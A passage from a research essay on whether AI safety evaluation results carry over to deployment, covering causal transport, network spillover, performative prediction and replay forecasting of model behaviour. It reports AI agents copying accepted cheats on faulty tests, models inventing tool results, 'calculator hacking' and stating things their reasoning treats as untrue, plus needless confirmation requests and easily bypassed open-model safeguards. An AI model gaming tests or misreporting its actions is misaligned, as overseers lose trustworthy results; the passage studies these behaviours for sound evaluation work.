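| After the fifth failure | 9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half the tests passing | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% but not all tests passing | 5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The intervals for the first and fifth failures overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain. The effect varies more clearly with test progress. The average effect of the same attack would be about 4.6 points if four in five failures happened near completion and the rest with fewer than half the tests passing, and 1.4 points if those proportions were reversed.

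Effects also varied with the agent's action. Sawarni and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna review an agent's proposed tool calls before they ran. For a customer-service agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data made almost no difference on average, but reviewing the subset that looked up account details raised the success rate. For a GPT-5 nano agent operating a simulated phone, reviewing time and calculation calls added 1.8 points to the score (−0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps added 6.9 (1.2 to 12.6). The phone results cover 49 overlapping groups of calls and are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so a few of the tools may stand out by chance.

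The effect of reviewing one call also depends on whether later calls are reviewed. An estimate from runs where half of the later calls were reviewed may not hold in a deployment where none are. Sawarni and colleagues therefore also used the randomised runs to estimate the effects of whole review policies, then ran nine policies directly. The measured gain fell inside the predicted interval for eight of them. This is encouraging evidence that one randomised dataset can be used to predict the effect of an untried policy in the same environment. However, the analysis assumes no interference between runs, and agents that share a record of each other's work would violate that assumption.

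### Transport across networks

When an agent's outcome also depends on its neighbours' safeguards, a new deployment can differ both in its agents and in which of them interact. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends selection diagrams to this case. In its motivating example, a government has tested a policy in a randomised experiment in Melbourne and wants to introduce it in Sydney, where it knows the population and the social network but has run no experiment.

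Each unit has its own treatment t, which is 0 or 1, and a neighbour treatment e. Du and colleagues set e to low, medium or high according to the share of neighbours who receive the treatment. Writing t′ and e′ for the changed levels, they define three effects:

- direct: E[Y | do(t′, e)] − E[Y | do(t, e)]
- spillover: E[Y | do(t, e′)] − E[Y | do(t, e)]
- total: E[Y | do(t′, e′)] − E[Y | do(t, e)]

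The total effect can differ from the direct effect plus the spillover. It will be smaller than their sum if an agent's own safeguard has less effect once its neighbours have one.

The adjustment uses a context w with three parts: the unit's own characteristics, its number of connections, and the average characteristics of its neighbours. Let μ(t, e, w) be the expected outcome in the source experiment for units with context w under treatments t and e. The transported spillover is then

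E*[spillover] = Σ_w [μ(t, e′, w) − μ(t, e, w)] P*(w),

and the other two effects follow the same pattern. The theorem needs w to separate the outcome from both kinds of difference, in the population and in the network. It also needs overlap, meaning that every context in the target, with every treatment combination of interest, had a real chance of occurring in the source. And e must capture everything relevant about the neighbours' treatments, so that it makes no difference which neighbours received them.

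This last condition is hard to meet for AI agents. In Vaid's experiments, the response to a cheat depended on its label and on who had written it, so recording only whether the share of cheating neighbours was low, medium or high would have left out a great deal. The formula also gives only the effect of moving neighbours from one level to another, not the level they will have in the target setting.

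Du and colleagues estimate the effects by combining a model of outcomes with weights that make the source units resemble the target. With good overlap and enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. They tested the method, TranCE, on real friendship networks from Twitch and Facebook with simulated treatments and outcomes. The figures are average absolute errors.

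| Method | Twitch, direct | Twitch, spillover | Facebook, direct | Facebook, spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TranCE | 0.051 | 0.381 | 0.080 | 0.879 |
| Outcome model without the weights | 0.057 | 0.434 | 0.079 | 0.886 |
| Model that ignores the network | 0.084 | 1.290 | 0.080 | 1.411 |

A model that ignores the network presumably predicts no spillover, so its error should be about the size of the true spillover. If so, TranCE's error was still around 30% of the true spillover on Twitch and over 60% on Facebook. Direct effects were much easier to transport, and reweighting added almost nothing on Facebook.

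In another test, Du and colleagues removed neighbour treatment from the outcome model. The spillover error on one set of Twitch transfers rose from 0.295 to 0.964, even though the treatment probabilities were correct. The weights could not compensate because most target units had many treated neighbours and few source units did. Error also rose with the structural difference between the source and target networks, with correlations of 0.66 on Twitch and 0.64 on Facebook. A developer can calculate that difference from the networks alone, so it could serve as a warning before deployment.

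Du and colleagues also ran a test on real outcomes from a weather insurance experiment in three regions of rural China. They predicted each region's effects from the other two. The figures are in percentage points of insurance take-up.

| Region | Direct, predicted | Direct, measured | Spillover, predicted | Spillover, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.6 | −0.7 |
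| 3 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

They count agreement in five of six comparisons, because the 95% interval around the prediction contained the measured value. This is good evidence for the direct-effect predictions but weaker evidence for the spillover predictions. In the two regions where predicted and measured spillovers agreed, the interval also contained zero, and the only region with a clearly positive prediction had a measured spillover of about zero.

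TranCE's theorem allows an agent's own treatment to work better or worse depending on its neighbours, but its outcome model adds the two influences together. This matters for safeguards in particular. Vaid's warnings, for example, worked much better when the record had no labels than when it showed the cheat as accepted. An additive model cannot represent such a difference, so the weights would have to correct for it.

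### When the answer is a range

If the developer can't meet all the conditions for a single number, the data may still rule out many values. Suppose nobody has measured exposure in the deployment, but there is good reason to think that between 5% and 40% of agents will see one accepted cheat and the rest will see none. The cheating rate for gpt-4.1 then lies between 12.9% and 39.8%. If the developer knows only that no agent will see more than one, the range is 9% to 86%.

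A condition left out of an evaluation can add more uncertainty than missing measurements. Suppose that only one task in ten has a faulty test in the deployment with 40% exposure. Those tasks contribute 4 points to the overall cheating rate. Vaid's figures for gpt-4.1 don't limit how much it might cheat on the other nine tenths, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. Most people would expect little cheating when honest code can pass, but that is an additional assumption, so the next evaluation should measure cheating on tasks with sound tests.

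These ranges need only arithmetic. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a general method. *Partial transportability* means finding the highest value a quantity could take in the target, across all causal models that fit both the source data and the selection diagram. There are infinitely many such models, but if each variable has a limited number of values, a finite description covers them all. If X and Y are both yes-or-no variables, there are only four ways Y can respond to X: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Each model can then be described by the probabilities of such responses, and a computer can search those probabilities for the highest value. For larger problems, the paper uses neural networks, which give the tightest possible bound only in the limit of unlimited data.

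One of their simulated examples compares three ways of predicting the same label and shows why good scores in several source settings are not enough.

| Information the predictor uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Highest possible error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's causes and a variable whose mechanism may change | 1% | 4% | about 90% |
| The label's causes only | 20% | 20% | about 20% |
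| A consequence of the label with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | about 5% |

A tester who chose the predictor with the best source results would get the one with the worst guarantee. More data from the same two sources would not reveal the problem, because the uncertainty is about a mechanism that may differ in the target.

The bound is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If someone leaves a variable unmarked and its mechanism does change, the true rate can lie outside the range, and readers can't detect this from the range's width.

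### Settings described at different levels of detail

Sometimes the test and the deployment record different variables. For example, a laboratory may know exactly which cheats each agent saw, while a company's dashboard shows only the average number per agent. *Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a coarse description can replace a detailed one. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) connects this theory to transport.

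An abstraction has two parts. A map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and a map ω turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention i under consideration,

τ(P_detailed under i) = P_coarse under ω(i).

That is, intervening in the detailed system and then summarising gives the same distribution as making the corresponding intervention in the coarse one.

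The average number of cheats each agent sees fails this test. If every gpt-4.1 agent sees one accepted cheat, the average is one and the predicted rate is 86%. If a third of the agents see three and the rest see none, the average is still one, but the predicted rate is 94% for the first group and 9% for the second, or 94%/3 + 2 × 9%/3 = 37% overall. No formula based on the average alone can give both 86% and 37%. For this model, the share of agents that see at least one cheat is a much better summary, because the rate rises only from 86% to 94% between one cheat and three.

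Felekis and colleagues treat ordinary transport as the special case in which both settings have the same variables and the same interventions. They look for a single map that turns the source's behaviour into the target's under every intervention. This requirement is stricter than Pearl and Bareinboim's, and individual effects can carry over even when no such map exists.

An approximate map can still be useful because its error gives a range for the target effect. The method can provide this range even when no transport formula exists or there are no data from the target. But the user has to say how far the mechanisms might shift, whereas Jalaldoust and colleagues ask only which mechanisms may differ and set no limit on how much. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the ranges contained the true value when the allowed shift was as large as the real one. A developer who underestimates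 the shift can't rely on the range to contain the true value. The practical algorithm also assumes linear relationships, which poorly describe agents whose cheating jumps from 9% to 86% at the first example.

### A procedure with three possible answers

1. Write down the factor, the alternative, the outcome and the target setting.
2. Draw the causal diagram and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ in the target. Leave a variable unmarked only if there is a reason to think its mechanism is the same.
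3. Look for measurable variables z that separate the outcome from the marks.
4. Check that the test covered every level of z in the target, and that neither the factor nor the deployment will change z. If the factor changes z in a known way, use the new mix of levels as weights.
5. If all of this holds, measure z in the target and apply the transport formula. The answer is a number, with its sampling error.
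6. If something is missing but there are defensible limits on it, calculate the lowest and highest results those limits allow. The answer is a range. It can be enough for a decision if all of it lies on one side of the highest acceptable rate.
7. If there are no defensible limits, or the range is too wide to be of use, the answer is no inference, and the developer needs a new test.

For gpt-4.1 in a deployment like Vaid's test, a measured exposure of 5% gives an estimated rate of 12.9%. If exposure is known only to be between 5% and 40%, the estimate is a range. That range would be enough to decide whether the rate is acceptable if the limit were 50%, but not if it were 20%. If an untested model replaces gpt-4.1, the new model's rate can't be inferred from gpt-4.1's results. For example, no reweighting of those results would have predicted that Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat.

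## Where adjustment fails because the ecosystem changes

To reweight a test result, a developer has to know how common each level of exposure is in the target setting, but that mix can change after the developer measures it. The ecosystem may change for reasons unrelated to the deployment (*drift*) or because of the deployment (*response*).

Let eₜ(1) be the ecosystem at time t if the developer introduces a factor, and eₜ(0) the ecosystem at that time if not. Under pure drift the two are always equal, but both change over time. Under response they differ. The effect a developer gets after deployment is

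P(harm | factor present, c, eₜ(1)) − P(harm | factor absent, c, eₜ(0)),

whereas an evaluation normally uses the same ecosystem on both sides.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both drift and response. An ageing population causes drift, because it changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs. A system that predicts how urgently patients need care may cause a response by changing which patients turn up. Tracking the mix of patients at one hospital isn't enough to tell the two apart. Comparing it with similar hospitals that lack the system would help, provided patients don't move between the hospitals.

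### Drift and the effect of refusals

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. A test can measure how often the model refuses, but the developer presumably cares about how much hacking the refusals prevent, which depends on whether refused users get equivalent help elsewhere. If refusals block 100 attempts a month and no substitute is available, they prevent all 100. If 80 of those attempts go ahead with help from elsewhere, the refusals prevent only 20, even though the refusal rate is the same.

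The obvious substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they take to catch up with publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and this figure is more relevant to refusals because users had an open model of about the same overall capability from then on.

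The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of four to seven months with other tests and slightly older models, and six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. The overall lag has also changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. A developer therefore can't assume that the overall lag applies to a particular kind of misuse, or that last year's lag still holds.

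The effect of refusals over time depends heavily on the lag. In the extreme case where refused users have no substitute until an open model catches up, and all of them switch that day, refusals would average 18% of their initial effect over the first year with the 64-day lag and 54% with the lag of six and a half months.

An equally capable model is a substitute only if it will also help, and recent open models mostly will. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Cost is also unlikely to deter users. AISI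 estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes such a change. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, because the model could build sophisticated exploits by itself. About five months later, GLM-5.3 could do this too, and anyone could download it. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. If it is roughly right, though, Claude's safeguards perform as well in tests as before but prevent less misuse. The head start kept some of its value, because defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and any they fixed stay fixed.

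None of these sources measured s. Some refused users will give up, and others will lack the skill to run an open model. So there is good evidence that the effect of one developer's refusals shrinks over time, but very little about how fast.

Adjustment can still work under drift like this. The developer can also reweight by the availability of substitutes, and can measure it again next month. The adjustment fails when someone keeps using the old value. The example may not be pure drift, though, because users whom one developer turns away add to the demand for models that refuse less.

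### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers study response under the name *performative prediction*. The name comes from philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes a promise instead of describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the term's use in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. One of the survey's examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges borrowers with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Borrowers may also change their payment habits to get a better score, and those habits then no longer indicate the same risk as they did in the bank's old data.

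Write θ for a model's parameters, z for a data point and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on it. The *distribution map* D gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that arises once people have reacted to model θ. The *performative risk* is the expected loss on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Safety evaluations usually don't measure performative risk, which is the loss of a model θ on D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying θ. If the test inputs come from traffic recorded under an earlier model θ′, the evaluation measures the loss of θ on D(θ′) instead. The two are equal only if changing the model doesn't change the data, or if the effects of those changes on the loss happen to cancel.

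Data collected after deployment can mislead too. Fybish and Susnjak describe software that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff give those patients extra care, so fewer return, and the predictions look wrong because staff acted on them. In contrast, if doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, the deaths will seem to confirm the predictions. A monitor that flags dangerous AI agents would resemble the hospital return software. If staff stop every agent it flags, none of those agents will do any harm, and the monitor may appear to raise only false alarms.

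A common remedy is to retrain the model on the latest data. If retraining converges, it produces a *performatively stable* model, which has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest performative risk of all. A developer who retrains a filter on each month's attacks may end up with one that further retraining can't improve, even though a different filter would have provoked less harmful attacks. To find that out, the developer would need to know how attackers would react to filters nobody has deployed.

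In practice drift and response occur together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this with a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that changes over time whatever the developer does, and αₜ is its share of the data. Suppose 70% of harmful requests come from people who never react to a filter, and 1% of those requests get through. The rest come from attackers who learn to get 20% of their requests through. Then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7% of harmful requests get through overall, although a test on old requests might have shown 1%.

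Lee and Zrnic prove that drift can make retraining more reliable. Let θₜ* be the stable model at time t. One round of retraining gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ*‖ ≤ (1 − αₜ)(εβ/μ) ‖θₜ − θₜ*‖,

where ε limits how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β limits how strongly the data affect the slope of the loss, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. If εβ/μ is 1.5 and all the data respond to the model, the bound allows retraining to move away from the stable model. If half the data don't respond, the factor falls to 0.75, and each round removes at least a quarter of the distance. However, the stable model itself moves whenever Pₜ changes, so fast drift can still leave the developer behind.

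These theorems assume a well-behaved loss and data that change only a little when the model changes a little. The basic theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. The assumptions of small data changes and no memory both fail in an ecosystem with a tipping point.

### What Trivedi and colleagues prove

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI research is solipsistic because it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. Once developers deploy a system among people and other systems that adapt, the rules by which its surroundings change come to depend on the system. They call this *endogenous non-stationarity* and distinguish three channels.

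- Behavioural: people change their habits and skills. Pilots who rely on autopilot can become worse at flying, so the pilot who takes over in an emergency is less able than the one the designers had in mind.
- Institutional: organisations change their rules and procedures. After employers bring in software to screen applicants, recruiters may revise their criteria and personnel departments their workflows.
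- Algorithmic: other AI systems retrain or adjust. Pricing algorithms that learn against each other can arrive at high prices without any agreement to collude.

The formal core of the paper is a proposition about when improvement on historical data makes a deployed system worse. Let J be the system's performance after deployment, θ its parameters and πⱼ the behaviour of another actor j. By the chain rule,

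dJ/dθ = (direct effect, with others' behaviour fixed) + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ).

The sum is the effect of everyone else's reactions. Suppose a change to a fraud filter would raise performance by 3 points if fraudsters carried on as before, but their reaction lowers it by 5 points. The score on old data rises by 3 points, while actual performance falls by 2.

The proposition assumes that the others respond in the way that is best for them, that their responses change smoothly with θ, that the direct effect is positive, and that the responses harm the deployed system. It concludes that performance falls if the responses are strong enough. The conclusion is correct but follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the proof is only a sketch. The proposition also doesn't show how often the assumptions hold, which is the important question. The last one sometimes fails because responses can help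 the system. For example, staff may learn which of an agent's requests to check more carefully, or a company may tighten its rules after a near miss.

Trivedi and colleagues argue for the rest of their case but do not prove it, including the claims that more capable systems provoke stronger reactions, that no system could predict all the reactions to its own deployment, and that a superintelligence built in the usual way is unlikely to cooperate. Their examples of people losing skills to GPS and spell-checkers are decent evidence that adaptation happens, but much weaker evidence that it outweighs the benefit of the technology. The paper also concludes that under endogenous non-stationarity "test performance does not predict deployment performance". That is too strong, because a small response to deployment leaves a small gap between the two, as the paper accepts for weakly capable systems.

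### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to predicting the effects of a new economic policy from statistical relationships in past data. He argued that those relationships depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently once they expect a different policy. The standard example is that unemployment historically tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might allow more inflation to reduce unemployment, but once firms and workers expect the inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and unemployment goes back up.

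Lucas thought economists could still predict how people would behave under a new policy by modeling what does not change with policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists have disagreed ever since about which quantities really stay the same. Evaluators can take the same approach to AI agents, but the same disagreement arises about what stays fixed.

### A calculation with feedback

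Vaid's network experiment, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, supplies figures for an illustration of feedback. Let x now be the share of agents who cheat, k the number of neighbours each agent sees, b the cheating rate among agents with no cheating neighbour, and p the rate among agents with at least one. If each neighbour cheats with probability x, at least one of them cheats with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. A *steady state* is a level of cheating that reproduces itself from one round to the next:

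x = b + (p − b)(1 − (1 − x)ᵏ).

Vaid found b = 2% and p = 44%. Now imagine a safeguard that halves p to 22%.

| Neighbours each agent sees | Cheating without the safeguard | Cheating with the safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 28.9% | 4.7% | 24.2 points |
| 6 | 42.5% | 13.8% | 28.7 points |

The safeguard does the same thing to each agent in every row, but its effect on the population is about thirty times larger with six neighbours than with one.

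This happens because cheating, like an infection, spreads when each case leads to more than one other on average. When cheating is rare, one cheat is visible to k agents and raises each one's chance of cheating by p − b, so it leads to about k(p − b) further cheats. With six neighbours, this number is 2.5 without the safeguard and 1.2 with it, so cheating spreads in both cases. With three, the safeguard lowers it from 1.3 to 0.6, and most chains of copying die out. With one, it is below 1 even without the safeguard.

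Reweighting by the old exposure would overestimate cheating here. Without the safeguard, 96% of agents in the six-neighbour population see a cheat. Applying the agents' response with the safeguard to that figure predicts 21% cheating. The steady state is 14%, because less cheating lowers the share of agents who see a cheat to 59%. The safeguard's effect on the population is therefore larger than the 22 points that a test on exposed agents would measure.

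If b were 4% instead of 2%, cheating without the safeguard would nearly double with one neighbour, from 3.4% to 6.7%, but hardly change with six. In a densely connected population, testers should therefore measure most carefully how agents respond to a cheat, because this matters far more than how often they cheat unprompted.

#### Comparison with the real networks

In Vaid's networks without warnings, cheating on the first problem had reached 30% when the experiment ended, well below 42%. Part of the gap arose because the networks ran for only a few rounds and a quarter of their members were planted agents that never cheated. If we start from the 11% that Vaid saw in the first round after the planted cheat and account for the planted agents, the equation gives 20%, 28% and 34% in the next three rounds.

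The remaining difference may come from assuming random mixing, where every neighbour is equally likely to cheat. In clustered networks, cheats are concentrated in one place, so fewer agents see their first one. The 34% that Vaid found in the random networks matches the equation, but this is weak evidence because p and b come from the same experiment and the difference from the clustered networks may be due to chance.

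The equation also assumes that six cheating neighbours have no more influence than one, and that agents respond the same way in every round. It uses pooled figures as if they were causal, but the 44% is an average over agents with different numbers of cheating neighbours, whom Vaid did not assign at random. Nobody cheated on the second problem in the network experiment, so p must be close to zero for that problem.

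### Thresholds and multiple steady states

If one cheat is enough to influence an agent, the equation has a single solution, and the population reaches it from any starting point. This changes if agents copy only after seeing two or more cheats. With k = 6 and b = 2%, the steady states would be as follows.

| Cheating rate after seeing two or more cheats | Low steady state | Threshold | High steady state |
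|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9% | 8% | 80% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 15% | 57% |
| 40% | 2.3% | none | none |

In the first row, a population that starts with 7% cheating settles near 3%, and one that starts with 9% climbs to 80%. A safeguard that lowers the response from 80% to 40% then lowers cheating by less than one point in a population at the low state and by 78 points in one at the high state. The two populations can have the same agents, tasks and connections and differ only in their history, which neither a test of single agents nor a description of the current rules would reveal.

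A weaker safeguard that lowers the response only to 60% would cut cheating from 80% to 57% in the high-cheating population and hardly at all in the low-cheating one. It would also almost double the threshold, so the low-cheating population could withstand a larger outbreak. A tester who compares only average cheating rates would miss this benefit.

Trivedi and colleagues think that deploying a powerful AI system can push a society from a good steady state into a bad one. They say that details of timing, scale and interface design might decide the outcome, and warn that network effects and habits could make the change hard to undo. Games with several players often have more than one steady state, but whether real deployments sit near a threshold is an empirical question. Trivedi and colleagues rely on general models of tipping points from social science.

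In Vaid's data, the first accepted cheat had most of the influence, which suggests a single steady state. But warnings could create a threshold. In a record of six teammates with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody had posted a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A mostly honest population would produce many warnings and stay honest, while a mostly dishonest one would produce few. The networks could not show whether this happens, because each started with a single cheater and ran for only a few rounds.

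### Carrying over the response instead of the outcome

An agent's response to a given exposure may transfer to an ecosystem that reacts, even though the population's cheating rate doesn't. The calculations above used the same b and p in every row of the first table and still produced three different effects. If the response does transfer, a tester could use it to calculate the outcome for the population.

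Let r(z) be the cheating rate at exposure z. Earlier, the target's weights were fixed numbers that the developer could measure. Now they depend on the outcome, and the transport formula becomes an equation to solve:

x = Σ_z r(z) P*(z | x).

The tester needs to measure r(z) in an experiment and work out P*(z | x) from who sees whose work in the target. The equation may have one solution or, if there is a threshold, several, and where the population starts determines which one it reaches. When the ecosystem is too complicated for an equation, the tester can use a multi-agent simulation instead.

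Software agents suit this approach better than people do. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn between sessions, so it should respond to the same input with the same probabilities in March and in June. This resembles Lucas's proposal, with the model's weights in place of preferences. The approach also suits a hospital triage system that changes only who arrives, because the link between symptoms and illness stays stable, as Fybish and Susnjak note.

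Vaid's experiments allow a rough check of how stable responses are. In five of them, gpt-5.6-luna saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and it cheated 95%, 96%, 96%, 96% and 100% of the time. These rates are very consistent, but rates this close to 100% have little room to vary, and the tasks were all of one kind.

The response to an unlabelled cheat was much less stable. The rate was 64% in one team experiment and 76% in another, but only 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour in the networks. A forecast for the networks based on the team figures, again starting from 11%, would have been between 60% and 74% cheating three rounds later, but the actual figure was 30%. The same model took part in all three experiments, so the difference must come from what the agents saw or which problems they worked on. The different programming problems are a likely cause, because one of the two in the network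 experiment produced no cheating. The response may well be stable once z includes the problem, but the developer has to know to include it.

### When responses change too

Earlier experience can change how an agent behaves even if its weights never change. Vaid's agents, for example, cheated more on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation. For agents with long conversations or memory files, z must therefore include what they saw before. Including this history is possible in principle but makes the experiment much larger.

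People learn more, and in ways that are harder to record. In one of Trivedi and colleagues' scenarios, junior radiologists train with AI annotations while senior ones lose practice, until both miss the errors that the AI misses. An accurate test of how well radiologists catch AI errors would then be wrong within a few years. The same could happen to staff who approve a purchasing agent's payments.

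Updating a model replaces its response r(z) altogether. Raschka's comparison includes three versions of Claude Fable, and its dates imply that the first reached its score in early June 2026 and the second in early September. The third was leading by December 3. A deployer who always moved to the latest version would have had to remeasure r(z) about every three months. A deployer can postpone this by staying on one version, but can't control which versions other agents use. Updates to those agents matter even if r(z) stays the same, because they change the inputs the deployer's own agents receive.

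The ecosystem can also produce exposures that nobody tested. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why developers can't simply model how others will adapt: large deployments create situations with no precedent, people react to predictions about themselves, and the number of possible combinations grows too quickly. If teammates can post ten kinds of message and an agent sees up to six at a time, there are 8,008 possible mixes, even ignoring order. Testing each one with 84 agents, as in many of Vaid's experiments, would take more than 670,000 runs.

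This objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary teammates. A tester doesn't need all 8,008 mixes if a simple summary, such as the number of cheats and warnings in view, predicts the response well, and the tester can check whether it does by running an experiment on a random sample of mixes. The objection is much stronger for attackers, who look for inputs the developer has never tried, so the most harmful exposures are likely to be missing from the test. Even a precise estimate of r(z) for known attacks is then little help in predicting the response to new ones.

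## Replaying past traffic with a new model

A developer who updates a model has to remeasure how it responds to the inputs it will receive in use. For a product with millions of users, nobody can list those inputs or their frequencies, but records of past use contain them in roughly their real proportions. In a *replay simulation*, the developer runs the new model on recorded inputs from an earlier deployment. Users and other agents do not react to what the new model does.

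In the transport formula, z then stands for the whole conversation before the model answers. Replay measures the new model's response to each z directly, but the weight on each z still comes from the old deployment, so the forecast can be wrong if people and other systems start sending the model different inputs.

### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

OpenAI has compared replay forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps.

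1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Freeze the list of behaviours and the instructions for the AI grader that detects each one. The share of replies a grader flags is the forecast.
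5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Freezing the graders matters because a change between steps 4 and 5 could create a difference or hide one.

The data were about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and did not include business accounts, coding agents or chats with attached files. The graders looked for 20 behaviours, eleven of which concerned harmful content or conversations, such as hate or help with violent crime. Many of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

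Williams and colleagues made only their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They registered one set before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A forecast can be used to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method tested each model on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These exist for nine of the 20 behaviours. For changes of at least 1.5 times in those nine, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the method predicted no change. Across all 20 behaviours, replay got the direction right for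 84% of changes this large. For smaller changes in the nine shared behaviours, replay did no better than the older method, getting 8 of 14 right compared with 9 of 14.

The forecasts of actual rates are harder to judge. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show (in cases per 100,000 replies).

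| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Last release (GPT-5.2) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 23 | 45 | 18 |
| Hate | 25 | 18 | 39 |
| Harassment | 37 | 56 | 63 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted one twenty-first of the actual rate, and would have led OpenAI to expect the rate to fall when it tripled.

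Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a log scale, over 60 pairs of behaviour and model. The most common behaviour was over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

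The registered test against last release's rates also gave no support for replay. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, and replay scored higher on 11 of 20 behaviours but no better on average. It scored higher on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the old rate is guaranteed to be wrong by at least that much for those behaviours, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. Replay did beat rate estimates from challenging prompts (p = 0.006 in the blind analysis). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made those estimates look worse than they were, which weakened the result to p = 0.047. They don't treat the corrected figure as confirmatory.

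Replay predicts whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself, partly because a bias that affects both models cancels in a comparison. For hate, both simulated rates were too low, but they rose from 14 to 25 while the real rate rose from 18 to 39. A developer could therefore estimate the new model's rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, this gives 54, which is closer to the actual 63 than the simulated 37. Over the nine behaviours with challenging prompts, it would have reduced the average error for GPT-5.4 only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

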